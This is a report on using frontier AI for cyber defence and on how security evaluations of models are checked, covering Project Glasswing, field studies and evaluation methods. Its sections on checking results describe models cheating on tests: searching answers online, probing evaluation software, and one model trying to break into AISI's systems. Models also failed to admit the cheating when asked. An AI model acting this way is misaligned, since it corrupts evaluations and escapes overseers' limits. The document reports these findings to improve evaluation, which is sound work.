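*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search by the UK AI Security Institute for misconfigurations in its own cloud platform. Misconfigurations are mistakes in how a system is set up, such as a permission that is too broad. The institute searched a staging copy of the platform, used for trying out changes, which had the same defences as the real one but no real data or users. It assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

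Staff tried three methods with several leading models:

| Method | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | A coding agent reviewed the code as a security expert would | Most "high" and "critical" reports, but many false or exaggerated |
| Automatic attack | An agent tried to break into the staging copy on its own | Found a serious misconfiguration |
| Attack with a human | A researcher approved each action and followed the best leads | Found the same misconfiguration |

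The misconfiguration let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data, but only by combining five steps. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

Code review was the easiest method to start but needed the most human time. Many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model claimed, and some couldn't be exploited. Engineers had accepted others as deliberate compromises or had already dealt with them elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could assess these reports, and their time is the hardest to spare. An attack that works on a running copy needs much less interpretation, which is one reason a company might use an attacking model for defence.

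The exercise also tested the institute's detection systems. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. This is useful because the same attack shows both what needs repair and whether anybody would have noticed an intruder. But as in the government hackathons, nobody ran the same search without a model, and the institute doesn't report how many findings were false.

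### Project Glasswing

The largest source of field evidence is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The project gave twelve launch partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was not available to the public, for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May.

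After a month, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. The figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they don't show what the same companies would have found otherwise.

Mozilla's results allow a rough comparison between models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a later release, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The better model presumably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla may also have searched more of the code or assigned more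 people.

#### Comparing companies with and without Mythos

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records to compare 13 organisations that had early access with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from all its models, so none of them could have joined the project. Most published flaws get a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared international list. Mosk counted the flaws that both groups published each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

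The method is called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, it estimates:

effect of access = (growth with access ÷ growth without access) − 1

If disclosures rise from 100 to 250 a month at the firms with access to Mythos, and from 20 to 25 at the others, the estimated effect is 2.5 ÷ 1.25 − 1, or 100%. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Mythos.

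Mosk's main estimate is a rise of about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose more, by about 150%, so minor flaws don't account for the rise. Mosk also compared the 13 organisations with 26 large non-Chinese firms. The ranges below are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison group | Months with access | Estimated rise | Range |
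|---|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | April–September | 119% | 46% to 228% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | April–May | 40% | −5% to 107% |

The second comparison stops in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access on 2 June, and some of the 26 firms may have been among them. The result is only weakly significant with the usual method, but a test designed for small numbers of treated firms gives stronger support (p = 0.031).

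The two estimates are closer than they look, because they cover different periods. The rise measured against the Chinese firms was also smaller at first. Compared with two months before access, it was about 27% in the first month, 68% in the second, and larger after that. The 40% estimate may also be too low. At the launch, Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it didn't name, and if any of the 26 firms were among them, some of the comparison group was using Mythos too.

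The 120% figure, however, may include the effect of other models. Chinese firms couldn't use any leading US model, including those released after the launch. Mosk tested whether access to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, explained the result, and the effect of Mythos remained. But for the later months, the comparison with Chinese firms can't fully separate the effect of Mythos from that of everything else that only US companies had.

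#### Anthropic chose the participants

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers as participants rather than choosing at random. If those companies were already planning a big search of their code in spring 2026, their disclosures would have risen anyway.

Mosk found no clear divergence between the two groups before the partners got the model, and a test using a made-up launch date in April 2025 showed no effect. These checks make a long-running difference in growth less likely, but they can't rule out the influence of plans that happened to start at the same time as the project. Besides providing the model, Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, and the publicity gave the partners a reason to make the project work. So a parcel company with two programmers shouldn't expect its results to double because it buys access to the same model.

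The effect of being in the project differs from the effect of using Mythos. The companies' own security teams went from publishing about 4 flaws a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct evidence that Mythos helped, but these flaws account for only about a third of the rise in disclosures. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had published no flaws in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos, but they may have had better public models, or the publicity may have drawn them to these companies' software.

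#### Did the extra flaws matter to attackers?

Mosk also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the partners' newly published flaws, but this does not by itself show that attacks fell, because the share also shrinks when the partners publish more flaws. Before the launch, the partners published roughly 380 new flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months of publication. If the partners publish 760 flaws a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9%.

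The number of exploited flaws didn't change measurably, though the data can't rule out a moderate rise or fall. Publishing more flaws doesn't seem to have caused a wave of attacks, but there is no evidence yet that it prevented any. Any benefit may take longer to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of these months' attacks before the launch.

Most published flaws are never used in an attack. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that of about 95,000 CVE numbers assigned this year, only around 200 were added to the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. A count of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a model has prevented.

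### What happened to the reports

Companies with access to Mythos kept up with the extra work, as far as Mosk could measure. They took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers. But this measure covers only flaws that the companies have fixed and disclosed, so it wouldn't show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

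Open-source projects have fewer people to do the work. Their code is in the hands of maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in such projects. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
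| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch, up from 6% on 22 May, when Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports. Only 1.7% of all candidates have a patch, but this is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because they have never seen most of the candidates.

Some of the delay comes before flaws are reported. Anthropic says it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they haven't had the capacity to report. Maintainers also have limited capacity, and Techzine reports that some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Since then, the number of patches has grown more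 than sixfold and Anthropic has published details of some findings, but most findings remain private to give maintainers time to fix the flaws.

#### What counts as a valid finding

The security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. These include duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer chooses not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms gave priority to findings of high or critical severity, so the rate may not apply to the 31,590 candidates that nobody has reviewed. Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports without this review.

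The curl project shows how much depends on the definition. In November it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities from a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it. Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), by the project's lead maintainer, gives the verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no real effect on security;
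- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed repair would have created the flaw it described.

Of the reports, 91% described real bugs, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. curl had recently tightened its criteria for vulnerabilities, which lowers the second figure. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but too long, and thought bugs were far too readily described as security problems. Few of the suggested patches were usable without changes. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

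Other maintainers also seem to disagree with Claude about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Sorting reports by Claude's ratings would therefore give maintainers little help in deciding what to fix first.

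Garrity has also questioned the number of repairs. In a November analysis, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, compared with 629 on its dashboard. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Since September, the ledger had gained 15 fixes and the dashboard 208. Garrity concludes that fixes have stalled. The dashboard figures contradict this, but outsiders can't tell which is right while most of the findings are secret. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject.

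#### The wider effect on maintainers

The Glasswing reports come from one developer. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 reports of all kinds of bugs, filed in 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. The share with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

These reports have become more reliable. Of those that maintainers judged, the share they confirmed rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. Security reports to curl also improved. The share that proved to be vulnerabilities had fallen below 5% when the project ended its paid reporting programme in January 2026, and was back to about 16% by April.

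AI-written evidence of bugs still needs checking. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers (steps or programs meant to demonstrate a bug), compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. A failed reproducer creates extra work because a maintainer has to find out whether the bug doesn't exist or the reproducer is faulty.

Careful reporting seems to help. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, after checking the claims and making sure the bugs could be reproduced. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected 2 and hadn't decided on the other 14. The confirmation rate is 70% of all the reports, or 95% of those with a verdict. Both figures are correct, but a trial that gives only the higher one leaves out the undecided reports.

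Leaving flaws in that queue has become riskier. According to Hackaday, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for connecting securely to other computers, have repeatedly seen a second researcher independently discover a flaw that AI tools had already found. An attacker could presumably do the same. OpenSSH's developers now plan to release repairs more often instead of saving them up. Garrity similarly found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them.

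### Analysts with and without AI help

Besides searching code, defenders handle alerts and suspicious emails. A few randomised trials have tested AI tools for this work. Because the analysts who get the tool are chosen at random, these trials avoid the selection problem in Project Glasswing.

| | Microsoft trial | Cloud Security Alliance trial |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | October 2025 |
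| Tool | Microsoft's phishing triage agent | Dropzone AI's investigation product |
| Task | Sorting emails that users had reported as phishing | Investigating two cloud security alerts |
| Speed | Up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute | 45–61% faster |
| Accuracy | 77% better | 22–29% better |
| Maker of the tool involved | Yes | Yes |

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the Microsoft trial. The 6.5-fold speed gain is a maximum, and it arises partly because the agent moves likely phishing emails to the front of the queue. If 10 of 100 emails are malicious and each email takes a minute to check, an analyst with a perfectly ordered queue finds all 10 in the first 10 minutes, compared with about one in a randomly ordered queue. Checking the whole queue still takes 100 minutes. Finding malicious emails sooner is a benefit, but the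 figure doesn't mean that analysts did 6.5 times as much work.

If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts, a 77% improvement also means that the analysts without the agent were right at most 56% of the time. An organisation with better analysts would have less to gain. Bono found that analysts with the agent weren't inclined to agree without thinking when it judged something malicious, although people often worry that such tools will have this effect.

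The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran the other trial with 148 people who work in security operations or incident response. According to Virtualization Review (2025), the control group used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft, while the other group used Dropzone AI's product. Both groups investigated two alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about a series of failed logins. The speed and accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance.

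Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study independent, but the same announcement says the company ran it in partnership with the alliance. The choice of the two alerts limits the study more than the company's involvement does. Both were already escalated cases in which a person had to confirm a malicious finding, so the trial can't show whether the tool helps analysts dismiss the false alarms that take up most of a SOC's time.

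Both trials are from 2025, and no randomised trial of analysts with newer models seems to have appeared since. The newer models are better at investigations, but they won't necessarily help analysts more. If analysts still have to check each answer, the checking may limit how fast they can work.

Longer studies in working SOCs show how analysts use a model when they choose the tasks themselves. In the *AI cybersecurity study* by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, only 4% of analysts' requests to ChatGPT-4 asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. Mostly they wanted evidence and context so they could decide for themselves. A question set that scores only the model's verdict therefore tests it on a request these analysts rarely made. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a large university's SOC, developing an AI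 assistant while analysts there used it on live cases. The analysts relied on knowledge of local systems, users and recurring alerts as well as formal procedures, and a two-alert trial leaves out most of that knowledge.

A SOC could combine the strengths of both designs by randomising its own alerts. For three months, the parcel company's software could assign each new alert at random to an analyst with the model or to one without it. Senior staff would later review a sample of cases from both groups, including dismissed alerts, without knowing which group each came from. The company would learn how much time the model saves and how many mistakes it prevents on real alerts. It still wouldn't learn about intrusions that never set off an alert, unless it also staged a few.

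## How results are checked

Suppose an outside evaluator gives a model 100 tasks built from break-ins like the parcel company's. In each task, the model searches logs and must name the first account the intruder used. The grading program counts 60 correct answers, for a raw score of 60%. That score could be wrong for several reasons, and the evaluator can check most of them before publishing it.

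### Faulty tasks

A security expert first works through the tasks using the same logs as the model. In five tasks, the logs don't cover the hour of the break-in, so nobody could name the account involved. The model failed all five. Excluding those tasks, it scored 60 out of 95, or 63%.

The expert should check every task, including those that the model solved. An evaluator who looks for faults only among the failures will mostly find reasons to raise the score. Running a program that does no real work also helps, because any task it passes is broken. This check would have exposed the flaw in DefenderBench's repair tasks, where a model could score well by returning the flawed code unchanged.

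A score doesn't show whether software faults affected the result. If the log-search tool crashes, for example, the pass rate still counts a failure by the model. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an article from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that tests of models with tools are prone to bugs because they depend on a lot of other software. Evaluators can find such faults by reading the transcripts. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests AI models, recommends this for spotting broken tools and tasks as well as cheating.

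A broken task can also cause a security problem. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task so that it had no solution. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model being tested kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage.

### Contamination

A model can remember an answer from its training data or find it during the test. CAISI treats these as separate problems. A test newer than the model can't have been in its training data, but the model may still find the answers online or in a file the evaluator left within reach. CAISI made this mistake with Cybench, the set of attack puzzles, by leaving one of the answers in a configuration file.

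Testers can check for memorised answers by asking the questions without supplying the evidence. Researchers used this method to find that some models already knew answers in BOTS v1. Testers can also compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends. If it solves 70% of the older tasks and 45% of equally difficult newer ones, it has probably seen some of the older ones.

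A model can pass the first check and still be contaminated. For example, it might be unable to recite an account name but still recognise a famous attack from the logs.

### Cheating

CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the method. The reviewing model gets a list of the known ways to cheat on a particular test, with examples of what to count and what to leave out, and a category for anything else. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported in late 2025:

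| Test | What the models did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 attack puzzles) | Found published answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Looked up later code that contained the repair | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without really solving the problem | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 attack tasks) | Produced the required effect without using the intended flaw | At least five models |

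The software repairs are the closest of these to defensive work. Each model tried each repair once, so the five cases added about one percentage point to o4-mini's score. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one puzzle, but none guessed correctly. CAISI may also have missed some successful cheating.

To decide whether a model cheated, NIST's CAISI asks whether the model used information that it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. An analyst might look up a malware family online, for example, but couldn't look up an account of a break-in that the company discovered an hour ago. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule, and CAISI doesn't try to judge whether the model understood what the evaluator wanted.

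AISI looked at attempts. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or doing something the rules forbid, in order to reach the goal by a shortcut. Its reviewing model read the records of attack tasks in which the tested models had to find a hidden string. AISI adjusted the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples to estimate how much it missed. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

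| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software. The reviewer may have missed some attempts, so the true rates may be higher. If AISI ran the other models about as often as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three GPT models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview.

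These rates don't show how much cheating inflated any scores. AISI says it reviews the transcripts behind its published capability scores by hand and, as far as it knows, none of those scores include successful cheating. Such review takes time and doesn't always make a result usable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.

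Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked them, the models didn't reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also poor evidence of whether they had cheated. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

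The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, while CAISI found that online answers helped only two of the newer and more capable models it examined. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made common tests impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable ones generally did so more often. However, these studies measured different things. A better model could succeed more often at cheating without attempting it more often, and models can pass an impossible test only by cheating.

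In the example, a reviewer finds that the model took 4 of its 60 correct answers from public reports about the break-ins. If the evaluator counts those four as failures, the score falls to 56 out of 95, or 59%. Blocking internet access and rerunning the four tasks would be better, since the model might have solved some of them from the logs.

### Does the grader agree with experts?

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that third-party evaluators compare an automatic grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample and check the grader for bias. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

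A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose that a model grades 100 incident reports and that experts then grade the same reports:

| | Experts approve | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader approves | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Grader rejects | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 86 of the 100 reports, but the grader's score of 30% is half as high again as the experts' 20%. It approves 90% of the good reports and 15% of the bad ones. The evaluator can use these two rates to correct later scores:

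true score = (grader's score − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15)

If the grader gives another model 45%, the corrected score is 0.30 ÷ 0.75, or 40%. This works only if the grader's error rates are the same for the new model's reports. They may differ if the new model writes bad reports more persuasively, or if the grader is the same model as the one being tested and makes the same errors, a risk in Anthropic's self-graded patches. The sample should therefore include reports from several models. At least two experts should grade it separately, to show how much agreement to expect from the grader. If the experts agree with each other only 85% of the time, a grader that agrees with one of them 86% of the time is doing about as well as it can.

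In the example, the grading program only has to compare account names, but an expert still checks its verdicts and overturns three. In those cases, the model had listed several accounts and one happened to be right. The score is now 53 out of 95, or 56%.

### How budget and harness move a score

The same model may score very differently when a second team repeats the test with a larger budget or a different harness. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's CyberGym score rose from 28.9% to 66.7% when Anthropic removed the $2 limit and allowed 30 tries per flaw. Extra tries help only with tasks that a model can sometimes do. If the model's chance of reproducing each flaw had been 28.9% on every try, it would have reproduced nearly all of them within 30 tries, but it failed on every try for a third of them.

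Longer attempts can also help models solve more tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular ran attack tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average attempt at the higher limit cost about $10. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice the budget of the last.

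Low token limits cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of an attack task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the leading models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used seven tests from several fields. On AISI's 71 attack puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens, so even their scores at that point underestimate what they could do.

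They also found that models gained more from resubmitting answers when they were told whether each one was right. Models could submit many times, and a run counted as a success if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. An attacker usually finds out whether an attack worked, but an analyst who names the wrong account may not find out for weeks. A defence test that gives this kind of feedback would therefore overestimate how well the model defends real systems.

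This may also explain why doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget on the BOTS v1 investigations added less than one point. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, and less where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. If so, larger budgets should help more with repairing code than with investigating an intrusion.

METR (2026) suggests that a single figure is enough if a score hardly changes with spending, but that the measure has to take spending into account if the score keeps rising. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of score against spending. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce four, and ten at $30 produce five, the costs per success are $50, $25 and $60. The most economical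 limit is therefore $10 per attempt, although $30 produces the most successes.

#### A developer's score and an outside run

It is hard to find both a developer's score and an outside run of the same model on the same security test. CyberGym comes closest. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark* (2026), a company's guide to the test, compares Anthropic's 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview with the best score in the original CyberGym paper, 22.0% for GPT-5. Anthropic used its own harness and tested all 1,507 flaws. The paper's researchers used other harnesses and tested 300 of the flaws, with a budget of about $2 each.

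The model, harness, sample and perhaps the budget all differ, so nobody can tell how much of the 61-point gap comes from the model. According to the guide, no outside team had reproduced the 83.1% result with the paper's settings by April 2026. The figure is plausible, given that depthfirst considered the test nearly saturated by August, but it is a developer's claim. To check it, an outside team would have to run Mythos Preview in both harnesses on the same flaws.

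### How uncertain is the score?

Suppose the evaluator picks one difficult task and runs it ten times, and the model succeeds three times. The success rate is 30%, but with so few runs the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10:

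- the centre is (0.3 + 0.192) ÷ 1.384 = 0.356;
- the distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.0210 + 0.0096) ÷ 1.384 = 0.248.

The interval therefore runs from about 11% to 60%. More runs narrow it slowly:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Published results often come from about ten runs. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed an attack on a simulated company network in 1 run out of 10, while the best model in earlier tests had completed it in 7 out of 10. The intervals for these success rates are 2% to 40% and 40% to 89%, so Kimi K3 is very probably worse, but its true success rate could be anything from negligible to substantial. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress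 in failed runs. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading US models reached 28.5.

Running 100 different tasks once each gives a better estimate than running ten tasks ten times each. If the model always solves three of the ten tasks and always fails the other seven, the evaluator has 30 successes in 100 runs but has learned about only ten tasks. The right interval for the model's success rate on other tasks of this kind is still 11% to 60%. NIST's *New Report* warns that common methods of analysis confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty. In a study of 22 AI models, NIST showed how a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question can help.

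The score of 53 out of 95 (about 56%) has an uncertainty interval of about 46% to 65%. All the corrections so far have moved the score by less than that uncertainty. The corrections still matter because more runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix a faulty answer key.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually choose the number of runs in advance, so they may spend money on tasks whose result is already clear and run out before getting a clear result on the others. AISI's free tool optstop sets the number of runs during the test instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method.

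As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability if the tool's statistical assumptions hold. It does this for each task and for each group of tasks. It stops running a task or group when either:

- the interval is narrow enough, by default with a 97% interval; in Pilditch's trials the target was a width of 5 percentage points;
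- the interval has almost stopped narrowing, so more runs would add little.

A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts could be mistaken for one that never succeeds, especially if testing stops early. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 points effectively becomes 1 point.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. He completed all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

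The nine settings used questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, as well as writing tasks, but none was a security test. A security test may have only ten long runs. At a success rate of 30%, narrowing the interval to a width of 5 percentage points takes nearly 1,600 independent runs, so only the second rule could stop such a test early, and that rule doesn't guarantee a precise result. In a simulation of pass-or-fail scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The tool looks useful for large question sets, but much less useful for a handful of expensive investigations.

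AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends first trying optstop on finished tests, then letting it report where it would stop, and finally letting it end runs. Tasks must also appear in random order, or an early stop might leave out all the hard ones. With any tool, an evaluator should fix the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who stops whenever the score looks good will publish scores that are too high.

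### Secret and open test sets

With an open test, anyone can look for mistakes and repeat the result. Microsoft found a bug in CyberSOCEval this way, and CVE-Bench has a new version that closes loopholes that had let models cheat. But models can train on an open test or look up its answers.

Keeping tests secret reduces both risks. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, beginning with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, a secret test can contain errors that no outsider will find. Secrecy also doesn't stop every kind of cheating, since CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was partly private and models still found ways around the intended flaws. A test also becomes less secret each time an evaluator runs it on a hosted model, because the questions pass through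 the developer's servers.

Evaluators can combine open and secret testing by publishing the method, the grading code and some sample tasks, and keeping the other tasks secret. They can report separate scores for the public and secret tasks. If a model gets 70% on the public tasks and 50% on equally difficult secret ones, the public score is probably inflated. An independent expert should be able to inspect the secret tasks, and the evaluator should replace those tasks regularly. This approach is better than a fully open test when buyers will rely on the score, but an open test is usually more useful for research on how to improve models.

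### What a published result should disclose

A reader can't interpret a score without knowing how the evaluator produced it. This is the least that the evaluator in the example should publish:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact name and version, with the dates of the test |
| Safeguards | On, as for ordinary customers; two refusals, counted as failures |
| Harness | Name and version, with a link to the code |
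| Tools | Log search and internet access |
| Budget | Up to 5 million tokens per task |
| Number of runs | One for each of 100 tasks; five tasks removed as faulty |
| Grader | Program that compares account names; an expert overturned three verdicts |
| Sponsor | Paid for by the evaluator; the developer gave free access to the model |
| **Result** | **53 of 95 (56%), 95% interval 46% to 65%** |

The evaluator should also explain the four answers it disallowed for cheating. If the developer paid for the test or could have stopped its publication, the entry for the sponsor should include that fact.

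Government testers already publish much of this. The report on Kimi K3 gives the token limit and the number of runs, and states that the US models had their safeguards switched off. For a later test of seven models on two simulated networks, AISI disclosed that it was based on 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. The US AISI (2024), as CAISI was then called, had already published a report on OpenAI's o1 model with sections on the harness, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty and transcript review.

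The International Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves tests of models with tools mostly to other documents, although many defence tests give models tools. Evaluators can disclose every item in the table without waiting for a standard or revealing any secret tasks.

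## What independent testing of security products has shown

Laboratories tested antivirus programs long before anyone tested AI models for defensive work, and they have run into some of the same problems. Companies that sell security products pay some of the testers, dispute the results and advertise the good ones.

### How a laboratory tests antivirus software

An antivirus program has to block malicious files and leave harmless ones alone, so a testing laboratory needs a collection of each. The malicious files should be new. AV-Comparatives' *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?* explains that the laboratory tests products against most of its real-world samples within minutes of discovering them, and runs each sample on all the products at once. If it tested one product a day later than the others, that product's vendor would have had an extra day to learn about the sample.

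A product could catch almost every new sample by blocking any file it didn't recognise, but it would also block the parcel company's own label-printing program. AV-Comparatives runs clean files through the same test system to find such false alarms, and its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) gives the results for March. A false alarm that blocks the label program would stop deliveries, so it is much worse than one that blocks an old photo viewer, which might bother nobody. *Guidelines to False Positive* (2018), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body of vendors and testers, recommends sorting false alarms by how critical they are.

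Vendors usually see their results before the public does. In the VB100 certification, which Virus Bulletin repeats about every three months, the laboratory first runs a provisional set of samples and sends the vendor preliminary results. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 procedures* give the vendor at least a week to dispute them. If Virus Bulletin decides a sample is unsuitable, it ignores the results for that sample.

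AV-Comparatives' *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* describes a test of 21 vendors' products in which the laboratory received 38 disputes over samples and accepted 25. All the disputed files did something suspicious, so they were borderline cases, and accepting the disputes changed no rankings or awards. Disputes can't replace the tester's own checks, because a vendor has no reason to challenge a sample that doesn't belong in the test if its product flagged it.

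AV-Comparatives has charged vendors since 2008, according to its *Fee structure*. The fee covers services such as bug reports, lists of samples and the right to use the laboratory's logo and results in marketing. The laboratory says the fee does not influence the results, and readers get the public results free. The fees make testing affordable, but they leave the laboratory dependent on the companies it grades, and a vendor with a poor result has little reason to buy the right to advertise it.

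### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

In February 2017, the testing company NSS Labs was about to publish a comparison of security products at the RSA conference. The comparison included Falcon, made by CrowdStrike, which later helped build CyberSOCEval. CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication. According to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results*, CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had obtained access to Falcon illegally, had ignored instructions to stop and had not completed the test.

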